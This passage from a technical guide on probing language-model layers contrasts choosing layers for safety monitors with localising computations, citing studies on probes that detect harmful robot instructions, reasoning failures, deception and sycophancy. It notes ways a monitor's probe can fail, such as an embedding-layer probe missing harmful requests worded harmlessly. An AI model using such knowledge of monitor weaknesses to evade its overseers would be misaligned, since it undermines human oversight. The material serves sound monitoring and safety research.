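Luo and colleagues add 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights can sum to less than one. If a source's weight falls sharply after retraining with this change, the source was probably acting as a default. An ordinary layer-weighting probe needs a default less, because its weights are the same for every input and $v$ can shrink its output.

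### Choosing layers for a monitor and locating a computation

A disagreement between a layer's learned probe weight and its ablation result can invalidate a claim about where the model computes a property, because that claim has to describe the model's own operation. The same disagreement can be harmless when the probe is used as a monitor, which only has to detect the property reliably.

| Pattern | For a monitor | For a claim about where the model computes the property |
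|---|---|---|
| Large weight, small gap | If the layer is redundant, a neighbour will probably do as well, so choose by cost and by performance on new data | No reason to single out this layer |
| Small weight, large gap | Keep the layer | The weight plot cannot rule the layer out |
| Large weight, negative gap | Drop the layer if the improvement holds on a second set of realistic data | Evidence about the probe's training, not about the model |
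| Zeroing and swapping disagree | Decide by the zeroing and retraining gaps | No evidence, since both tests leave the model intact |
| Gap in the probe, none in the model | The layer is fit to read, but test it again after any further training of the model | The property is readable there, and its use is unproven |
| Gap in the model, none in the probe | There is no need to read the layer | The model needs the layer, perhaps for something else |
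| Weights and gaps agree | Keep the layers if the equal-weight control agrees too | Evidence only that the probe relies on these layers |

The layer where a monitor's probe scores best can be the wrong one to use. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful instructions to robots. When the search covered every layer, it picked layers at the input end of both robot-control models, usually the token embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. A probe on the embeddings can only detect which words occur, so it would probably miss a harmful request in harmless words. The study then excluded the first quarter of the layers, under a rule fixed before the new results were seen. Even so, the chosen layer in one model ranged from 11 to 24 across five splits of the data.

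The exact layer often matters little. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that probes performed similarly across a broad range of upper middle layers in two Qwen3 models. Performance peaked at layer 23 in both, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the interval at the peak overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Adding a third adjacent layer to a two-layer probe improved it by less than the width of the interval. When layers are this similar, testing the candidates on realistic data is a better use of effort than refining their ranking.

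*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows why realistic data matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for deception had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the training data could not show which of these layers was best. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12, where the best probe reached only 0.71 on role-playing dialogues in which deception took a different form.

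They also looked for the five neighbouring layers where adding a direction most changed the model's own judgement of whether a text showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |

For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, the best layer to read came nine or ten layers after the last of the best layers to steer. A monitor for these should read layer 19 or 20, even though steering works better much earlier. That doesn't make the earlier layers the place where the model computes the behaviour, because on unfamiliar data about deception and high stakes, steering them changed how the model judged a text but hardly changed the text it wrote.
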